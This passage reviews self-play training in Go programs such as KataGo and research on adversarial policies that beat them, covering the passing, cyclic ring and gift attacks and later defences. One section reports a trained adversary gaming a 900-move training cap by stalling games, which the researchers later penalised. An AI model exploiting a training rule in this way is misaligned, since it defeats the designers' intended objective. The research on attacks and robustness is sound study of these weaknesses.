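The main 2019 run used about 27 Nvidia V100 graphics processors for 19 days, or 513 GPU-days. KataGo finished slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, the Facebook program that Tian and colleagues had trained with about 50 times as much computation, and won 239 of 400 games against it with equal search. After those 513 GPU-days, KataGo had also beaten the earlier networks of Leela Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, but not the strongest ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* omits this limit when it reports that KataGo had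 beaten Leela Zero. According to the training history on KataGo's project page, the 2019 version was level with roughly the 200th Leela Zero network, and KataGo overtook the strongest in a five-month run that ended in June 2020.

The KataGo networks that researchers attacked in 2022 took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, or about 41 years on one GPU. The public training run that produced them continues on volunteers' computers, and by April 2026 KataGo's training site listed 93 million games from nearly 1,400 contributors.

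One KataGo network can play on many sizes of board. According to KataGo's notes on its methods, the 2020 networks trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 and also played at a high level on boards with more than 20 lines, which were not in their training. Marcus's complaint that each copy of AlphaZero could handle only one size of board therefore applies to how DeepMind trained it, not to self-play in general.

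### Which positions self-play visits

A program that starts every game from the empty board reaches some positions constantly and never reaches most of the others. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros counted how often each position occurred when AlphaZero-style programs trained on Connect Four and Pentago. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequency of the nth position was proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. The most common position therefore occurs roughly 250 to 1,000 times as often as the thousandth.

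Branching alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a game has seven legal moves in every position and players choose at random. The starting position occurs in every game, each position after one move occurs in a seventh of games, each after two moves in a 49th, and each after three moves in a 343rd. The 343 positions after three moves take ranks 58 to 400, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. Neumann and Gros got a similar curve from random play under the real rules, and skilled play changed the curve's exponent only slightly.

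In Connect Four, a solver can work out the true result of any position. Neumann and Gros found that the networks' value estimates tended to be less accurate for rarer positions, even though these come later in the game, have fewer continuations and took the solver far less time.

Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and checkers are exceptions to the smooth curve. In both, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are very common. The largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones because they had become more accurate in the endings but less accurate in the openings, where more was still at stake. Neumann and Gros also describe an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on positions from human chess games. The networks solved more puzzles when every position counted equally in training than when common positions counted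 more. None of these experiments used Go, but together they suggest that training on positions as often as they occur in ordinary play is not the best way to learn.

A program's own preferences further narrow the range of positions it practises. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the program stops playing it, the stored games contain no examples of it, and the network learns to give it almost no probability. Wu's notes show three positions in which an older KataGo network gave the correct move probabilities of 0.11, 0.03 and 0.008 per cent. A search normally never visits moves this unlikely. Noise can make the search try one, but on an empty board it has only about a 3 per cent chance of favouring any particular move in each search. Later versions of KataGo direct half of the noise towards moves that look unlikely but still more plausible than most legal moves. Wu describes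 the evidence that this helps as only suggestive.

A gap can last throughout training, as it did with ladders. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions as it trained. Its mistakes became rarer, but they increased each time the researchers reduced the size of the adjustments, before falling again. Some remained at the end, even when the search grew from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's design leads it to memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern. Rarity probably contributes too, because players who can read a ladder don't play out a losing one, so a stronger program's games should contain fewer ladders to learn from. Wu's ladder input gets around both problems, but could only be added once someone had noticed that ladders were a weakness.

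### Starting games from positions that people chose

A more general remedy is to change where games begin. In the 2019 run, Wu mixed in several kinds of unusual position, all without human games:

- In 5 per cent of games, the program departed from its normal play early on, after about nine moves on average on a full board. It drew between three and ten moves at random, evaluated each once, and played the best. It then adjusted White's bonus points to make the game fair.
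- Another 5 per cent were handicap games, in which Black could get up to three extra moves at the start.
- At 2.5 per cent of positions, the program also tried an alternative move, usually drawn from its policy but sometimes completely at random, and searched for the best reply. These samples taught it to answer moves that a full search might never choose.

Wu thought these settings had little effect on overall strength. The aim was to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, where people play moves that strong programs don't.

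KataGo's 2020 run used no outside positions in its first 117 days of training. In the last 40 days, 5 to 10 per cent of the material came from human games and other external sources, according to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release note. Some of it supplied starting positions, and the rest supplied "hints", positions in which KataGo had to search a particular unexpected move more deeply. KataGo still played all the training games against itself. One target of this material was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening.

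The 40-block network's rating hardly changed in the four weeks after the outside positions were added, going from 1,687 to 1,690 Elo, although it had gained 74 points in the three weeks before. It then rose to 1,919, which KataGo's training history attributes to smaller adjustments at the end of the run. According to the release note, the new networks might even be slightly weaker in self-play, because they had to learn shapes that seldom occur there. But the ratings came from games between KataGo networks, which rarely reach those shapes, so they could not show much of the benefit. The note expressed hope that the networks would do better against other opponents, but this remained to be tested.

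Training much more heavily on one position had a clear effect on how KataGo played it. The 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, may be the hardest ever composed, and people have written books about it. Earlier programs, including KataGo, missed most of the key moves. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained the final 2019 network for another week on 28 processors, starting about 70 per cent of games from positions in the problem. A sixth of these games began at the problem's first position, and the rest began at later points in human solutions or in lines the program itself preferred. Wu gave the program no information about which moves people thought best.

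By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves in the human solutions, including one of the strangest in the last few days, and had proposed new ones. The best human line had Black winning by three points, while KataGo preferred a line in which White wins by one or two. Nobody has proved either answer, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes such attempts as inconclusive. Wu ran no control, and the learning settings also changed slightly. Even so, a network that had failed at this problem after millions of ordinary games made this progress within a week, mainly because its training games started from different positions.

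Concentrated practice on some positions can also make a network worse at others. In 2023, KataGo's developers trained a network for a few months only on 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes it as probably among the strongest on that board, even compared with newer networks, but warns that it will have lost its ability to evaluate other board sizes. Wu had kept 30 per cent ordinary games in the *Hatsuyoron* run to prevent this. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that, since December 2022, the main run has also included hand-written positions from one family of attacks on KataGo.

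### Letting the program choose

In all these cases, a person had to know which positions the program was neglecting. KataGo also has an automatic method, but it only reweights positions that have already occurred. It spreads half of each game's training weight evenly over the recorded positions and distributes the other half in proportion to how far the search's move probabilities differed from the network's. In the earlier example of moves A and B, this difference is the policy loss of 1.26 minus the unavoidable 0.56, or 0.70. If one of a game's 50 recorded positions accounts for a tenth of the total difference, it enters the training data three times on average instead of once. Wu's notes list this method among the larger improvements between the 2019 and 2020 runs.

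*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) instead changes the positions from which self-play games start. Its method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier training. Each new game begins either at the normal start or at a position drawn uniformly at random from the archive. One version of Go-Exploit archives positions that occurred in games, and the other archives positions that the search only considered.

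Trudeau and Bowling trained 30 copies of each Go-Exploit version, and 30 of plain AlphaZero, on Connect Four and 9×9 Go. At the end of training, the Go-Exploit versions scored between 59 and 64 per cent against AlphaZero in Connect Four and between 64 and 67 per cent in 9×9 Go. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 65 to 100 points in Connect Four and 100 to 125 in Go. A third of the way through the Go runs, the lead had been about 200 points. They also tried adding Wu's scheme of unusual openings and branches to AlphaZero in Connect Four, and it helped, but much less than Go-Exploit did.

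Go-Exploit has two advantages over AlphaZero that are hard to separate. Its games reach a wider range of late positions, because AlphaZero varies its moves only near the beginning of a game. Its games are also shorter, so each round of training gave it about twice as many game results to learn from. Its value estimates were more accurate than AlphaZero's even in games from the empty board, which made up all of AlphaZero's training but only part of Go-Exploit's.

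Choosing every archived position equally often becomes wasteful as the program improves, because it already handles most of them correctly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore look for positions that the program misjudges. They define the *regret* of position s_t in a game that ends at step T with result z as

R(s_t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V(s_i) − z)²

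The sum runs from that position to the end of the game, and V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at step i. If that value stayed at 0.8, indicating a likely win, and the player then lost (z = −1), every term is 1.8² = 3.24. If it stayed at −0.9, indicating a likely loss, every term is 0.1² = 0.01.

The formula works only for positions that occurred in a finished game. For positions that the search considered but the game never reached, Tsai and colleagues trained one extra part of the network to rank them by likely regret and another to estimate that regret. After each game, the highest-ranked position becomes a candidate for a store, which held 100 positions in the main experiments. Half of the new games start from the empty board. The other half start from a stored position, chosen with probability proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the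 regret of another is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the program averages the position's old regret with the new one, so a position is chosen less often once the program handles it well.

Tsai and colleagues compared this method with plain AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in three games, using small networks. They rated the players by their results against an AlphaZero network from halfway through training, and also tested them against established programs:

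| Game | Go-Exploit, Elo relative to AlphaZero | Regret-guided, Elo relative to AlphaZero | Outside opponent | Wins against it: AlphaZero, Go-Exploit, regret-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | −20 | +76 | KataGo | 45.5%, 49.5%, 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | +20 | +70 | alpha-beta program in Ludii | 51.7%, 52.9%, 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | −38 | +84 | MoHex | 83.6%, 89.2%, 91.1% |

The average gain over AlphaZero is 77 points. Go-Exploit learned faster at first and then lost its lead, which fits the argument against choosing positions uniformly. Yet it did better than AlphaZero against all three outside programs, including in Go and Hex, where its rating was lower than AlphaZero's. The differences in Go and Othello are small, but in Hex, which of the two does better clearly depends on the opponent.

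The comparison gave each method the same number of training positions, but not the same computing time. With these small networks, regret guidance made each round about 25 per cent slower. Jones found that ten times the computation added 500 Elo in Hex. At that rate, 25 per cent more computation would add nearly 50 points. The rate may not apply to these runs, but much of the 77-point gain could disappear if each method had the same computing time.

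A second experiment avoids most of this problem, because it uses a larger network, for which the overhead is only about 3 per cent. Tsai and colleagues took a strong 15-block network for 9×9 Go, which already won 69.3 per cent of its games against a KataGo network of the same size, and trained it for 40 more rounds with each method. AlphaZero reached 70.2 per cent and Go-Exploit 69.2, so neither made much difference. Regret guidance reached 78.2 per cent, a gain of about 80 Elo, by finding mistakes that ordinary self-play had left in place. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a full-size board.

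Tsai and colleagues also show that, in 9×9 Go, the average regret of positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 while they were in the store. Some of that fall would occur without any learning, because a position can enter the store after one unlucky game, and its next result will probably be less surprising.

### How good a curriculum self-play is

Self-play from the empty board can produce superhuman players, but it is not the best curriculum available under the same rules. These experiments kept the rules, the win condition and the equally matched opponent, changed mainly where games began, and produced stronger players from the same number of training positions. West and colleagues' training on endgames first had already suggested that a better curriculum was possible. An equal opponent keeps the result in doubt, but the program may already understand most of the positions in a game.

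Regret guidance also misses some mistakes, because it finds them only through surprising results in self-play. Suppose the program wrongly evaluates a group as safe, whichever side it is playing. Neither side attacks the group, the game ends as predicted, and the regret is close to zero. The position never enters the store, however many games the program plays. An opponent without this error could win by attacking the group, and much weaker programs later beat KataGo this way.

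## Adversarial policies that beat KataGo

Self-play can leave a mistake unpunished when both sides share it, but a separately trained opponent can look for such mistakes directly. Researchers freeze a finished program's weights and train a second program only to beat it. They call the second program an *adversarial policy*, or adversary, and the frozen program its *victim*.

### Attacks before KataGo

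Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, because the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the runner by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The blocker from that training won 47 per cent of games. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker for less than 3 per cent as long, and it won 86 per cent while lying contorted on the ground, without ever standing up.

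To find out why, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78 per cent of games, but it won 99 per cent of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. Training had to find the particular postures that made this runner fail. The runner's practice against older opponents did not protect it, presumably because none of them had played like the adversary.

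These robots used no search, which might have caught such errors. In 2022, Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked players that did search, including a copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary learned by AlphaZero's method, except that its search used the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves. They first tested the method on opponents for which the best response is known. For example, against a limit Texas hold'em player that always calls, the adversary achieved about 97 per cent of the highest possible score.

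In Go, their adversary won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero's raw network and 65 per cent when AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, according to the later paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The strength of this copy of AlphaZero is unclear because it had never played KataGo or a person. In that paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their co-authors estimated its strength from three reference points, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol.

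### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022, so their victim's strength was less in doubt. They could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. In the game, their adversary could only place stones or pass.

The adversary's training kept most of KataGo's method but replaced one of the two players with KataGo itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

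The adversary also uses a modified search, which draws the victim's replies at random from the victim's own policy. An ordinary search models the opponent as looking for its best move. Suppose a trap wins unless the victim replies at one particular point, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 1 per cent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary search would soon find the reply, send most of its simulations there, and rate the trap close to −1. In the adversary's search, the reply turns up in about one simulation in a hundred, so the trap's average value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

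This calculation treats the victim as a raw network even when the victim uses search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. It is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used the raw-network version for most of the work.

The adversary's network had six blocks, compared with KataGo's 40, and needed about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position. It started from random weights and would at first have lost every game against the full-strength victim. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who will own each point, let the adversary learn something even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also built a curriculum from the older networks that KataGo's developers had published. For their main attack, the adversary first faced an early network without search and moved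 on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. After 11 networks, it played the last one with search, which started at 2 visits per move and doubled repeatedly up to 131,072. The adversary had to win three-quarters of its games before each doubling.

The adversary trained with the same win condition as KataGo, and its games also got harder as it improved. But people chose the order of its opponents, and those opponents did not learn from it. In self-play, a trick tends to stop working as the other side learns to answer it, but it keeps working against a frozen victim, so the adversary can build its whole game around it.

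### The passing attack

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary takes a corner of the board and scatters stones elsewhere, in areas that KataGo surrounds. A human player would regard the scattered stones as dead and KataGo as far ahead. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The computer then scores the board with the scattered stones still on it. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo gets no points for most of its territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted that it would win by 135 points on average, but the adversary's next move ended the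 game with KataGo losing by 86.

Go players complained that this was a trick of the scoring system. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several pointed out that KataGo would win these games under the rules people use, in which players agree on which stones are dead. One commenter thought KataGo deserved praise for passing when a human opponent would want it to.

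Wang replied that KataGo had trained on the rules used in the matches. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that such rules made up between a few per cent and 20 per cent of its training data. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and the options that make it pass early for human opponents' convenience were switched off. The rules automatically remove some dead stones, but only inside territory whose surrounding stones would survive any number of consecutive enemy moves. KataGo's territory in the published games did not meet that test.

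Wang was right about the rules, so these were real losses. But the critics were also right that the mistake is shallow, because a little search reveals what happens after two passes. In later tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits, and the adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the study by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, had reported a win rate above 80 per cent against a KataGo with nearly superhuman search.

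Much cruder attacks could also beat KataGo when it played without search. In that setting, the strongest network lost 45 per cent of its games as Black to random moves near the edge of the board, and an earlier network lost every game to completely random moves.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own permanently safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The patched version won 46 per cent of its games against the original KataGo, so it was nearly as strong. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team added the patch to stop new adversaries from settling on the same trick.

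The patch also created a weakness, because it often prevented KataGo from passing when it should. In a standoff called *seki*, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the correct move is to pass. One adversary, which Wang and colleagues had started from an early KataGo network, learned to win by exploiting this weakness but lost to the original KataGo. They therefore tested their main attack on both versions.

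### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced an adversary that wins by capturing a large ring of stones. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the following matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | original | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
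| 4,096 | original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could reasonably be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Still, KataGo usually lost even though it searched nearly 17,000 times as much as its opponent. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

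The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues put at 14 per cent of the computation spent on KataGo. It played about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's 57 million. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much towards the end of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, already won 94 per cent of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

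A Go expert on the team analysed one typical game move by move. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary played White.

1. The adversary plays poor, unusual moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 per cent.
2. At move 20, the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board that a good player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and lets KataGo take the centre.
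3. From move 74, it starts to use the "dead" stones. KataGo's stones surround them and join up into a ring, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves.
4. At move 189, KataGo has its last chance to save the ring with a simple move. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. The ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

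In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes more gradually.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a huge margin. In the sample games that *Adversarial policies in Go* lists against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has little left if the capture fails.

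### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post. KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. A natural way for it to judge a group's safety is to pass counts of liberties along the connected stones and add them up. If the group branches like a tree, each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route, but in a ring, a count can travel all the way round and be added again. The network might then count 12 or 18 liberties for a ring that has six, and judge it safe when it is about to run out of them.

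Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in this account. As evidence for it, he found that breaking the ring usually removed the mistake, even when the rest of the tactical situation stayed the same. Wang and colleagues got similar results by switching the colour of one stone, which hardly affected the true state of the game but greatly changed the network's evaluation. They traced the difference to a few of the 256 pattern detectors in the network's 26th layer.

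However, a literal miscount may be too simple an explanation, because KataGo's hand-made inputs already include liberty counts. The network may instead pass a broader signal of safety around the ring. The LessWrong post also questions whether miscounting is the whole explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his account predicts that KataGo would solve them.

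Wu also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. A simple method of judging groups would therefore be right almost all the time, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one.

Search is of limited help because the network may overrate the ring in nearly every position searched. To correct the error, the search has to follow the right moves almost to the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight.

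But the adversary had also learned to set deeper traps as its training curriculum gave victims more search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against victims using little search with 25 against KataGo at ten million visits. The last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. They also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

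### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues next tested the adversary, without further training, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs used enough search to beat top professionals.

These win rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should not win any games. Its search was also handicapped because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. The team reported that its wins again came from capturing rings. Wu tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. The weakness therefore seems common among Go programs that combine AlphaZero's training with this kind of network. The low win rates may mostly reflect how hard it is to lead an unfamiliar opponent into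 the right position.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the KGS server. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program still had enough points to win.

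Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would expect to beat any opponent. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096. Others have since used the method against several programs, including FineArt, a leading Chinese one.

A person can learn the adversary's general plan, adapt it to another program and carry it out even from a terrible starting position, so the adversary did not rely on an exact arrangement of stones that only a computer could find. However, nobody is known to have used the plan before the adversary found it, although professionals and amateurs had been studying with KataGo since 2019.

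The cyclic adversary plays very badly against people. Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White, and beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team put the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, so it might have done better with an accurate model of them, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have made much difference.

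### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong professionals, and a novice beats the adversary, so no single rating can describe these results. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points and would place it far above any human. Based on its games on KGS, it would rank among beginners, thousands of points lower.

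Exploitability is a better measure of this weakness. It is how much more the best possible opponent would average against a player than perfect play by both sides would give. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, two perfect players average zero if each has Black equally often. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of games and lost 2.7%, an average of about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, even though it would beat almost anyone who plays ordinary Go.

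The adversary learned from the same win condition as KataGo and by nearly the same method, except that it trained against KataGo instead of against itself. Its training therefore never penalised moves that only other opponents would punish. It even does worse against a very early KataGo network than against the strongest one, because the early network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of them happen to save its ring of stones from capture.

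These results are hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles fade as players get stronger. The adversary trained only to win, unlike the artificial players in their proof about Go. The picture also implies that a player near the narrow tip of the top should beat all much weaker players, whatever their style, but KataGo does not.

The spinning-top picture could still hold if KataGo is a long way from the tip, unlike the strongest players in the small games that Czarnecki and colleagues tested. This reading seems somewhat more plausible, but it makes the prediction less useful. If a program can be far stronger than every human and still be in the wide part of the top, we can't infer from its strength against people that self-play has dealt with the cycles.

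### Whether to call KataGo superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the strongest Go programs are not superhuman because strong human players can beat them. Some commenters on the post objected that an algorithm had found the winning strategy, using up to 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation and querying KataGo's network throughout. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that if a player beats the world champion with a move a computer found at home, the win still counts.

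Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman. They estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move, and that with 512 it would have an Elo rating of about 4,500, over 600 points above the top-ranked player. They derived these figures from a chain of comparisons starting with ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals. This method requires adding Elo differences from one opponent to the next, which is valid only if results are transitive. That assumption fails badly for their own adversary, but it probably holds well enough among players of ordinary Go, like those in the chain.

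*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, still calls programs trained by AlphaZero's method superhuman and lists the attacks on KataGo among their imperfections.

That usage is reasonable if "superhuman" means that a program gets better results than any human against opponents playing ordinary Go. It is wrong if it means that no human can beat the program, because Pelrine did so repeatedly. Nobody knows how exploitable the best human players are, because nobody can play a million practice games against a frozen copy of a champion. But a professional who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, while JBXKata005 kept losing to the same plan because its network was frozen and could not learn between games.

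## Three attempts to remove the weakness

A frozen network cannot learn from its defeats, but its developers can train it further. KataGo's mistake looks easy to correct. When its stones form a ring around a small enemy group, it only has to capture that group before the adversary captures the ring, which an amateur can do almost every time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: practice on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Several members of the team had worked on the original attack.

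The goal of the three attempts was a program that does not lose through mistakes a person of ordinary skill would avoid, that corrects its mistakes when it searches more, and that takes a lot of computation to beat. The researchers measure this last property as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without searching more than its victim. For half the games, this can never exceed the computation used to train the victim, because anyone who repeats that training gets an equal player. A successful attack gives only an upper limit, since another attack may need less computation.

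Their figure for each adversary includes the computation used to train any earlier adversary from which it started. They also estimate that KataGo's training took more computation than the earlier study estimated, which puts the original cyclic attack at 10 per cent of its victim's computation instead of 14.

### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, David Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo still played both sides of these games.

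The original adversary eventually stopped winning altogether. But an attacker can also resume training, and each time researchers did this, they found a cyclic attack that worked:

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins, KataGo at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | not given | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | not given | 13% |
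| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network had trained over three times as much on unusual ring positions as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network nearly five times as much. The May 2024 network had also trained on positions from the attack on its predecessor, which the team had disclosed to Wu. This worked against the adversary from that attack, whose win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent.

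The team then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for another 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the 41,511 GPU-days that KataGo's training had taken. The resulting adversary, shown in the last row, builds a larger, more oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped the run to save computation.

The large-ring adversary also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained to beat that network. Part of the December network's apparent resistance therefore came from a weaker attack, so the rising win rates do not mean that the defence made KataGo worse. The adversary trained against the December network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that the extra practice had left fewer attacks that work.

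More search helped KataGo, but not as much as it should have. KataGo needed more search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original attack, could also carry out the new ones without computer help. Against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to make the attack with the fixed inner shape work. The large-ring attack worked on the third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine made the harder attack succeed. The decisive move against the ring also threatened to capture some valuable stones next to it, so it looked like an ordinary move with another purpose.

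### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that had nothing to do with rings. They took a version of the original adversary saved before it discovered the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, although that network is already stronger than the best humans at about 64 visits. The adversary had used 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

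The adversary first leaves a group of stones in KataGo's territory that ought to die. KataGo then plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could ordinarily capture one stone in return and keep the group from making a second eye, but here that would recreate the board as it was before that move, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary saves the group by completing its second eye.

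KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It began offering stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived one enemy group, and KataGo lost the game because another gift at move 366 revived a second.

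The gift attack quickly becomes less effective above about 1,000 visits, because the damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift and a modest search of that area finds it. Pelrine managed the attack only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the adversary can keep adding moves between the last chance to escape and the capture.

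After Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions. Yet the adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. The mistake is probably old, but this adversary had learned to lead only certain networks into it.

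The gift adversary also exploited a rule that Tseng and colleagues had added so that training could run efficiently. Go has no limit on the number of moves, but they stopped long training games at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out with repeated captures until 59 per cent of them reached the limit. The researchers began counting such games as losses, which reduced the share to 22 per cent. They then made the penalty worse than that for the heaviest possible defeat, and the stalling stopped.

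### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions can cover only attacks that have already been found, so for their second defence Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender. They started with the undefended June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, KataGo trained first, playing 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so the games against the adversary supplied about 10 per cent of its training positions. Preliminary tests had suggested that a much larger share would damage its ordinary play. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version. This resembles AlphaStar's league with one exploiter at a time, except that the adversary continued training from its previous version instead of starting afresh.

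KataGo learned each defence quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 per cent of games against its current training adversary, but it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though an amateur could beat these adversaries. It also remained resistant to the earlier adversaries, probably because its store of training games was large enough to keep examples from every round.

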